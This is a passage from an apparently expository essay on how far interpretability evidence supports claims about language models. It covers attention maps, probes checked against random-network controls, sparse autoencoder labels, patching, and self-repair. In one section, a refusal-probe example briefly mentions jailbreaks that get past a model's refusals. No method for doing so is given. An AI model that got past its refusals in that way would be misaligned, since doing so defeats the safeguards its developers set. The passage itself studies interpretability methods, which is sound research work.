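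Sinks also occur in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and divide each image into patches that serve as tokens. *AnswerMap* (September 2026) tests whether attention shows where such a model locates an object. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, to point at the object matching a description such as "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", then checked whether attention was high at the point it chose. Their score is the probability that the map cell containing that point has higher attention than a random cell, so chance is 0.5.

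On 800 images, attention scored 0.380 at its best layer and 0.464 at the last layer, and rollout scored 0.457. The best layer also stayed below 0.5 on two other sets of images, although rollout reached 0.543 on one of them. The researchers attribute the low scores to attention sinks. The map hardly changed when the description changed, because most of the weight stayed on patches unrelated to the description. A fixed map will score below chance if the objects people ask about tend to lie outside the patches with the most weight.

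The researchers were promoting their own method, which asks the model about one strip of the image at a time and scored 0.824 or more on the same images. But attention's poor score does not depend on that method, and the researchers chose the attention layer using some of the test images, which could only raise its score. A more serious limit is that the result varies between models. The best attention layer in the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 0.634.

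They also greyed out the eight of 64 cells that received the most attention and asked the smaller model the same question again. For questions about writing in the image, this changed 18.8% of previously correct answers, compared with 8.2% for random cells. For questions about objects and their relations, it changed 3.0%, compared with 4.5% for random cells. Attention thus gave some information about which cells mattered for questions about writing, but none for questions about objects and their relations.

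Attention can also stay nearly the same while the output changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models that are told not to use a particular word and sometimes use it anyway. In the cases where most failures occur, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently, but a reader could not use the averages alone to tell which answers obeyed the instruction.

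### Attention between genes

Biologists also use attention maps. Single-cell models are transformers trained on measurements of each gene's activity in individual cells, with genes as tokens. Researchers have interpreted a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. This conclusion is about cells, so it also assumes that the model has learned which genes control which, and not just which genes tend to be active together.

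In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested the premise on 280 experiments in which biologists had turned one gene down and recorded which others changed. For each experiment, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention weights in the model Geneformer and scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that did not. Attention scored 0.704, and a simple correlation between the genes' activity levels scored 0.703. Three much cruder rankings, which didn't take into account the gene that had been turned down, scored between 0.81 and 0.88. The best of them ranked genes by how much their activity varies in general.

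Kendiukhov also tested whether attention added anything to the three crude measures. Together, the crude measures scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. In a second type of cell, general variability scored 0.866, attention 0.747 and correlation 0.658. Someone who compared attention only with correlation would have reported a success, but adding attention to the crude measures again made almost no difference.

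Kendiukhov also disabled the heads whose weights best matched a database of known regulatory relations. Disabling the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads left the score between 0.701 and 0.704, with no significant loss, whereas disabling 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposed regulatory heads do not causally contribute to predicting what changes.

The removal results may be weaker evidence than they appear. The starting score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13. If the removal tests also took their scores from that layer, disabling heads in layer 13 or later could not have changed the score, because a layer's attention weights depend only on the layers before it. The best matches to the database were in late layers, while a random selection would include many early heads. This would explain why random heads seemed to matter more, and why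 disabling all of layer 14 gave exactly the starting score. The comparison with the crude measures does not have this problem and is enough to undermine the usual interpretation of these maps. The weights may still contain some biological information, since early layers partly matched known protein interactions and late layers partly matched known regulation.

### Attention patterns as predictors

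In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether attention patterns on familiar inputs can predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar ones, even if the patterns do not cause that behaviour.

In one experiment, researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones, reading from the left. The string "())(()" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule at its third bracket. The training data contained no strings of this kind, so all the models could classify strings like those in training almost perfectly while disagreeing on strings like this one.

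Li and colleagues then looked for heads that distinguish the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. They counted a head if its weights from the end of the string separated the two groups on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

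A model's training settings, such as its number of layers, also help predict which rule it follows. When Li and colleagues tested on models held out at random, the settings alone gave an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the attention heads. But on models with combinations of settings absent from the predictor's training data, the settings did little better than chance, at 0.54, while the heads still gave 0.73.

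They then replaced every head's attention weights with equal ones to test whether the patterns affected the models' behaviour. Some heads always favoured the positions that broke the nesting rule, and models with these heads followed the rule less well after the change. Other heads switched between the two groups of positions depending on how the string ended. Models with these heads followed the rule better after the change, so a pattern that predicted rule-following was actually reducing it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. A head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb again predicted which rule a model would follow, but flattening or averaging its attention made almost no difference to the model's behaviour.

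Li and colleagues salvage the claim that, among models trained like this, those with this attention pattern usually follow the nesting rule. The pattern predicts the behavior much as a falling barometer predicts a storm, and holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. This claim about a population of models does not require any weight to have affected any output, so it needs none of the three premises and gives no support to the claim that "Mary" mattered to GPT-2's answer.

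Claims about a population of models also have to be checked on many models. Li and colleagues could calculate the 96% because they had many similar models and knew how each one behaved on the new strings. They acknowledge that these conditions may not hold for models in use. Someone with a single large model and a suggestive attention map has no such figure and would need another way to find out how often that pattern misleads.

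## Activation traces and claims of representation

An activation can reflect everything earlier in the text, so researchers can use it to support many more claims than they can with an attention weight. Suppose a probe reads GPT-2 small's activation at the final "to" and predicts with 95% accuracy (an invented figure) whether the person receiving the drink was named first. A researcher could make any of four claims based on a result like this.

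| Claim | In the running example | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | A probe can recover the property from the activation | Accuracy on new sentences, well above that of always guessing the commoner answer |
| Encoding | The model has learned to represent the property there | Lower accuracy when the same kind of probe is trained on networks that have learned nothing |
| Use | The model relies on the property when it chooses "Mary" | A change in the output when an experimenter changes that part of the activation |
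| Meaning | The probe's direction stands for "recipient named first" | Tests on varied text, including cases where rival descriptions of the direction disagree |

A probe's accuracy shows only that information can be decoded from a layer's activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. The probe's success shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

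The claim about what the direction represents can be wrong even if the model uses the direction. In sentences with only two names, the recipient was named first whenever the giver was named second, so a direction that tracks the giver would give the probe the same accuracy. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require other kinds of sentences, such as ones about three people.

### A film-review probe and a dead salmon

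Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. They averaged each sentence's activations over all its tokens, then computed the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. Several components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not seen, even though the network had never been trained and so had learned nothing about films or English.

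The paper's title refers to a brain scan from 2009. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling. They compared the signal in each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) during the photographs with that during rest. They counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce it less than once in a thousand tests. This threshold picked out a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

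A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them will pass such a test by chance. When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. They also found that 67 of 260 comparable studies published in one leading journal in 2008 made no such correction.

The film-review result only partly resembles the salmon result. Méloux and colleagues marked a component as correlated when its p-value was below 0.05, so about one unrelated component in twenty would qualify by chance. But chance correlations would not help a probe on new sentences. The probe probably works because even a random network gives each word a consistent vector.

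Suppose the network assigns "great" the vector (0.9, −0.4), "awful" (−0.2, 0.7) and "film" (0.1, 0.5). Then "great film" averages to (0.5, 0.05) and "awful film" to (−0.05, 0.6). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 0.45 for the good review and −0.65 for the bad one. The network's numbers are random and unrelated to what the words mean. The probe learned from the labelled reviews which numbers go with praise.

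### Measuring the error rate with random networks

If a network has learned nothing, the claim that it has learned to encode sentiment is false. Running a method on many such networks therefore shows how often the method supports a false encoding claim, much as Chadwick's test did for the Vienna flash counts.

Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. They compute a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and the same score for B randomised networks. If m of the randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

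p = (1 + m)/(B + 1)

They applied the test to a trained BERT with B = 20, using 1,000 review sentences. At every layer, the sentiment probe beat random guessing, the usual baseline, by a wide margin. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks, although the later layers had a growing lead over them. When they trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and by much less than they beat the usual baseline.

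A test with only twenty random networks is crude. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random network that does as well as the trained one raises the p-value to 0.095. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment from training. Testing twelve layers also introduces the salmon problem on a small scale, and the simplest correction would require at least 239 random networks.

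Researchers had already used random controls on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the maps. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

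Plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed when the weights did. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. A viewer could easily have mistaken the picture for an explanation of the network's answer.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of such tests depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted that object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for networks with random weights. An error rate measured on one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

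### Information that a model does not need

A probe for a property can pass a random control even when the model does not use that property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for verb tense. Both main verbs in every training pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell right answers from wrong ones. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

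They then trained probes to tell past tense from present, a task on which guessing would score 50%. These are the results for one type of recurrent network.

| Starting word vectors | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Tense was equally easy to decode whether or not it could have helped the network with its task. The probe could not have succeeded by memorising verbs, because its test sentences contained different main verbs from its training sentences. Most of its accuracy above chance depended on word vectors trained earlier on other text. Someone who saw only the probe's 82.9% accuracy might have concluded that the network had learned about tense by training to judge inferences.

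In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings made of a's and b's. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, which didn't affect the answer. Probes could detect the c well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. A network with spare capacity apparently keeps information about its input that the task doesn't require.

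These experiments distinguish between a network encoding a property and using it, and showing use requires an intervention. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If researchers remove a property from the activations and the network performs just as well, the network did not need that property.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

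Researchers often interpret a neuron or direction by finding the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from novels included characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and apparently well-supported meaning.

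Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a random sample or had strongly activated a neuron or direction. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the random samples of sentences. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

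Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of text occupies its own region, so a different group of similar sentences lies furthest out in each. The annotators correctly identified what the ten sentences had in common, but this often reflected the region rather than the direction.

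"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes directions along which a concept becomes more common anywhere in the model's activation space from directions where this holds only within one dataset. The paper reports evidence of both, so it doesn't rule out directions with stable meanings. A researcher who tests a direction on only one dataset can't tell which kind it is.

### How automatic labels are scored

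A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label, so researchers use language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure:

1. For each feature, collect up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe in a few words what they have in common.
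3. Assemble 100 test passages, of which 50 activate the feature and 50 random ones do not.
4. Give a second language model the description and ask it which passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of passages the second model gets right, so guessing would score 0.5. In one variant, called "fuzzing", the second model sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. In another, called "simulation", which takes more compute, it predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the actual activations.

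A description can score high and still be too narrow, because the score only measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active in text like the test passages. Suppose a feature responds to the word "keys" in any context, but the 15 passages that activate it most strongly all come from articles about computer security. The first model writes the description "cryptographic keys". If 45 of the 50 active test passages are also about security and the other five are about house keys, the second model can accept the 45, reject the five, and reject all 50 random passages. The description then scores 0.95. Something like this may explain the misleading label in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study.

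Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a random control to these scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for smaller models.

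The features themselves were less alike than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i. A feature that is active only on "keys" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it tended to be lower, and did not rise in the same way. Their features mostly responded to one token or a few, and such features are easy to label. The usual score does not reward a feature for being abstract, so it missed the difference.

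Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at a random value and trained only the part that decides when the feature is active. In another, they fixed the contexts that activate each feature and trained the directions. In a third, they trained each direction but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third version scored 0.88 for its labels, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

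That result is less surprising given that a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length. That is a large component in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions typically have similarities of about 0.02. The stricter controls did worse on several measures. When the activating contexts were fixed at random, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

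The strict controls came closest to the normal autoencoder in a test of how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Korznikov and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 0.70 with both random directions and a normal autoencoder. They note that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Picking the best of 73,728 features is similar to the practice criticized in the salmon study, although here the chosen feature must also work on new examples.

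They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, so they could check the features against a correct list. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features match the directions that produced the data.

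### What random networks preserve

Some would object to calling the random-BERT result a false positive. The activations of a random network really do contain information about the text, and the probe is right to find it. Heap and colleagues raise the same possibility about sparse autoencoders. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large stock, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

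Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the short list of active ingredients, z, is the same, so an autoencoder that recovers z from a random network has found real structure. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these networks can even make their inputs easier to describe sparsely.

One of their controls supports this explanation. They replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so "keys" never had the same vector twice. Label scores then fell almost to chance. The random networks had scored well because they still treated every occurrence of a word alike.

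The objection leaves the decoding claim intact. Sentiment can be decoded from a randomly initialized BERT, just as it can from the text of the review. An activation computed from a text can't contain more information about the text's sentiment than the text does, but training can change how easy that information is to extract, for example with a linear probe.

The objection doesn't justify the encoding claim, which is about what the model has learned. If "encodes" just means "contains information about", then a BERT with random weights and a printed page can both encode sentiment, and the word adds nothing to the decoding claim. The objection doesn't support the use claim either, because a network can contain information that has no effect on how well it does its task, as it did in the experiments on tense.

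The objection supports only modest labels for what a feature means. If a feature in a random transformer is active only on "keys", then "active on the word 'keys'" describes it accurately. "The model's concept of a key" suggests that the feature groups keys with other things that open locks, or separates door keys from piano keys, and a response to one word is not evidence of either. Adebayo and colleagues similarly concede that a saliency map unaffected by a network's training may still be informative about its architecture, but they say people should use it only where knowing the architecture is enough.

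Random networks do not always match trained ones. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who studied transformers trained on chess games and found that sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not correspond to rare and distinctive inputs as many words do, so the inputs would contain less of this structure for a random network to preserve.

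The right control also depends on what the researcher wants to credit to training. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Predictions from the word vectors that enter the first layer were already about 100 standard deviations better than random guessing. To find out what the later layers had learned, they used a control that kept those trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. Predictions from the trained model's final layers were still about 25 standard deviations better than this control, so training had made location easier to read from those layers than if the same word vectors had passed through random ones.

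## Patching results and claims of mechanism

Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, and the usual intervention is patching. Patching lets researchers "make definitive causal claims", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states, but only some narrow ones. A claim of mechanism is much broader, because it covers which parts of a model produce a behaviour and how they work together.

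### One patch, step by step

Lincroft and colleagues describe a patching experiment as using two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). In the first pass, the experimenter stores h_ℓ(x′), the activation at the final "to" in layer ℓ for the source sentence x′, in which Mary gives the drink. In the second, the experimenter records the metric m(x), the lead of "Mary" over "John" on the running example x. With the invented scores, this lead was 3.5. In the third, the experimenter runs x again with the stored activation in place, and the lead falls to 0.6, a change of −2.9. Researchers average such changes over many pairs of sentences.

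Judea Pearl's do-notation distinguishes setting a value from observing it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use it for activations, and in their style the measured quantity is

E[ m(x | do(H_ℓ = h_ℓ(x′))) − m(x) ]

where H_ℓ is the activation that the experimenter sets and E is the average over the chosen pairs. The narrowest sentence it supports is something like "In GPT-2 small, over these pairs, replacing the activation at layer ℓ and the last position with its value from the source sentence lowered the right name's lead by 2.9 on average." This is a causal claim, and a very secure one, because the experimenter changed one thing and held everything else fixed.

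*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a patching score as an average over a population of intervention tests that the researcher chooses. An average drop of 2.9 could come from a drop of 2.9 on every pair, or from a drop of 5.8 on half of them and none on the rest.

A large effect can also be guaranteed in advance. After the last layer, the scores for the next word depend only on the activation at the final "to". Patching there therefore shifts the lead completely, in this case from 3.5 to −3.4, whatever the network has learned. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that replacing the whole state at such a point has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. A score of 100% at the last layer is thus no evidence that the model does anything special there.

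### The name-completion circuit

Wang and colleagues based their account of GPT-2 small on many patches of different kinds. Their source sentences had three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer, but the grammar is the same.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Three Name Mover Heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, directly raise the right name's lead, and two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower it. The researchers then looked for what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend mainly to the second "John". Patching these four heads shifted the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Tracing back one more step, the researchers found heads that respond to the repetition of "John".

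Those last heads could be passing on which name is repeated, or where that name first occurred. Replacing their output with output from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the correct name's lead at least 88% as much as patching the four heads in layers 7 and 8 did. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mostly pass on a position, which a single patch between two sentences could not have shown.

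To test the circuit of 26 heads, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original lead. They also predicted that if GPT-2 small picks the recipient by detecting a repeated name, the unmodified model should struggle when both names occur twice. After they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

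This prediction is better evidence of a mechanism than the size of any patching effect, because it concerns new text and an intact model. But it supports the claim that the model uses repetition more than it supports the role of any particular head. The circuit did less well on a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. In the worst case found, removing a set of heads left them 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original lead.

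### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The three levels that Joshi and colleagues used to grade published claims also come from Pearl, who places causal questions on a ladder with rungs for association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues' main example is a model that refuses harmful requests, though some prompts, called jailbreaks, get past its refusals.

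| Rung | Question | What the answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from the layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
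| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, what change would have produced a refusal? | That change would have produced a refusal in this run | It would do so for other inputs |

To test whether an activation h predicts the model's response y, such as a refusal, we compare p(y | h) with p(y). To test whether setting the activation to h̃ changes the response, we compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The two tests can give different answers when the activation and the response share a common cause.

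An estimand, the exact quantity a claim is about, shows how far a patching result falls short of a claim such as "these heads are the mechanism". For a set of components S, patching shows that

E[ p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x) ] ≠ E[ p(y | x) ]

so changing S is enough to shift the output on average. "The mechanism" also implies that the model needed S. For a particular prompt x₀, this means that the output without S would have been different:

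y_{h_S ← 0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

Joshi and colleagues place this second claim on the third rung, and argue that ordinary patching lacks the structural model that such claims require. That requirement seems too strict for claims about activations alone. A language model's scores are a fixed function of its parameters and its input, so an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with S removed, whereas nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo under identical conditions. McGrath and colleagues say of neural networks that "we know the causal model with complete certainty". Claims about concepts, such as what the language model would have output if it had represented John as the recipient, still lack a structural model, because nobody knows exactly which activations would differ.

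Rerunning one prompt doesn't address the other gaps that Joshi and colleagues list. Here are several of them, applied to name completion and to facts.

| Gap | Common claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency to necessity | The model needs this head to answer "Mary" | Changing the head can change the answer, but other routes may also lead to "Mary" |
| Existence to uniqueness | This is the circuit for completing names | A circuit with matching behaviour exists, and there may be others |
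| Tested prompts to all prompts | The head does this in any text | The effect holds for the sentences tested |
| Control to representation | This direction is the model's concept of the recipient | Moving the activation along the direction changes the answer |
| Mediation to storage | This layer stores the fact | Changing the layer's activation changes the answer |

In a pilot study of published claims, 41% were worded one level more strongly than their evidence supported, typically because researchers had patched or ablated a component and then described what it "performs" or "encodes". One paper on factual recall used both "stores" and the more accurate "mediates factual predictions", so weaker wording was available.

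### Sentences about an intervention

This framework resembles the inferential view of evidence that Bogen and Woodward attacked. Using it means assigning claims to rungs by their verbs and working out which claims follow from which results. The equivalence class is also defined by a relation between hypotheses and evidence, since it contains every hypothesis that the evidence does not rule out.

The ladder of causation assigns evidence to a rung by what the experimenter did. Suppose a table shows that the lead of "Mary" was 2.9 lower when an activation had a certain value. This result is an association if the researcher sorted ordinary runs by that activation, and the effect of an intervention if the researcher overwrote it. The number is the same in both cases, so a reader has to know how it was produced to decide what it supports. Bogen and Woodward made a similar point about data in general.

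The do-operator puts part of that history in the sentence itself, as Votsis recommended when he proposed adding facts about instruments as premises. This also suits Boyd's view that evidence should include how people produced it. So the framework is inferential in form, but its most important premises are about a process. Some of that process is still missing, because the estimand, intervention class and equivalence class don't include how many heads the researcher tried first or how often the procedure would indicate a mechanism where there was none.

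### Removing a part that others replace

According to Lincroft and colleagues, an unchanged output after a patch means that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. A similar inference about ablation, that a component hardly matters if removing it barely changes the output, fails for the name-completion circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, but other heads now had strong direct effects on the output. The researchers called the eight strongest of these "Backup Name Mover Heads".

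In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that was recalling facts, such as which sport a player plays. They measured a layer's importance by the direct and total effects of removing it. The direct effect is the change in the output when everything else stays at its original value, and the total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less when a layer was removed.

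When a middle layer was removed, other parts of the model compensated and restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer directly adds 2.0 to the score of an answer, removing it might lower the score by only 0.6, because the first number measures the layer's direct contribution and the second measures what is lost after the other parts compensate. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the layer that normally contributes to it or the parts that compensate when that layer is gone.

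Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows compensation, so dropout is not required for it, although it may have contributed in GPT-2.

More recent work questions whether anything steps in at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect behind the right verdict. Many later components already opposed these neurons in the intact model. When the researchers weakened the neurons' signal, the opposition weakened too, which from outside looks like help. They describe a later component's contribution as

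E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the neurons' signal, from 1 when it is normal to −1 when it is fully reversed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. One that switched on only after damage would produce a bend, but lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others with a median error of 9% of the component's range. In the name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

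This account also shows that "removing" a neuron can mean very different things. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart (invented values). The midpoint, 2, contains no information about which statement it was, so it corresponds to λ = 0. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, well past the value for the false statement. This reverses and doubles the signal the experimenter meant to delete. Ahmad and colleagues confirmed their law only between −1 and 1, so it may not hold at −2.

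They argue that counterweights are the single explanation of self-repair, but they tested mainly one task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports at least two kinds of response in another model, Pythia-410M. Backup heads contributed more after the researchers removed certain earlier heads entirely, but not when they cut only the direct connections from those heads. Heads that normally suppress copying, however, contributed more after the researchers cut the direct connections.

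Compensation also makes some components hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone. The eight known backup heads outranked a random other head only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the Name Movers were removed raised this to 94%.

### The choice of metric and source sentence

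The invented patch lowered the lead of "Mary" from 3.5 to 0.6, which is 42% of the way to the source sentence's −3.4. If only the two names are possible, the probability of "Mary" fell from 0.97 to 0.65, which is 35% of the way. If the metric is whether the model still prefers "Mary", the patch had no effect. A slightly stronger patch that took the lead to −0.1 would score 52% on the first metric and 100% on the last. Reporting a share of the gap in scores is now standard. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Heimersheim and Nanda for this, along with a 2024 guide to patching metrics and methods by Zhang and Nanda.

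The source sentence can matter even more. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined why noising and denoising disagree. Let Y(a, M(b)) be the metric when the model runs on sentence a with component M set to the value it has on sentence b. If a is the original sentence and a′ the source, the two effects are

noising: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

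Noising measures what the component adds when the rest of the model is processing the original sentence, while denoising measures what it adds when the rest is processing the source. The difference between the two is an interaction, or how much the component's effect depends on everything else. On the same 1,000 pairs of sentences, denoising gave Name Mover 9.9 an effect of 2.575, ranking it first among the 144 heads, while noising gave it an effect of only 0.294, ranking it twelfth.

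When the source sentence swapped the two names, the two rankings nearly agreed, with a correlation of 0.919 in GPT-2 small. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Swapping the names also hid part of the circuit. A swapped sentence still contains a repeated name in the same place, so heads that detect repetition behave much as before, and patching them changes little. One of these heads ranked second of all 144 with three-name sources, but outside the top 26 with swapped names. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task".

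The effects of single heads can't simply be added up either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit increase the lead when the circuit is intact and reduce it when the circuit is ablated.

### Directions that the model leaves dormant

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation, hoping to isolate one concept. Makelov and colleagues (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) showed how this can produce a convincing effect through a route the model was not using. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe the toy network from that work. It stores an input number x as the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second entry plus the third. The output is therefore always x and comes entirely from the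 third entry. The first entry is disconnected, because it varies but has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the original input is 1 and the source input is 5. Their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). If we patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two entries equally, we add the part of the difference that lies along it, (2, 2, 0), and get (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input, so the patch is a complete success by the usual standard. But it didn't change the third entry, the only one that normally carries x to the output. Instead, the difference in the disconnected first entry made the patch activate the dormant second entry.

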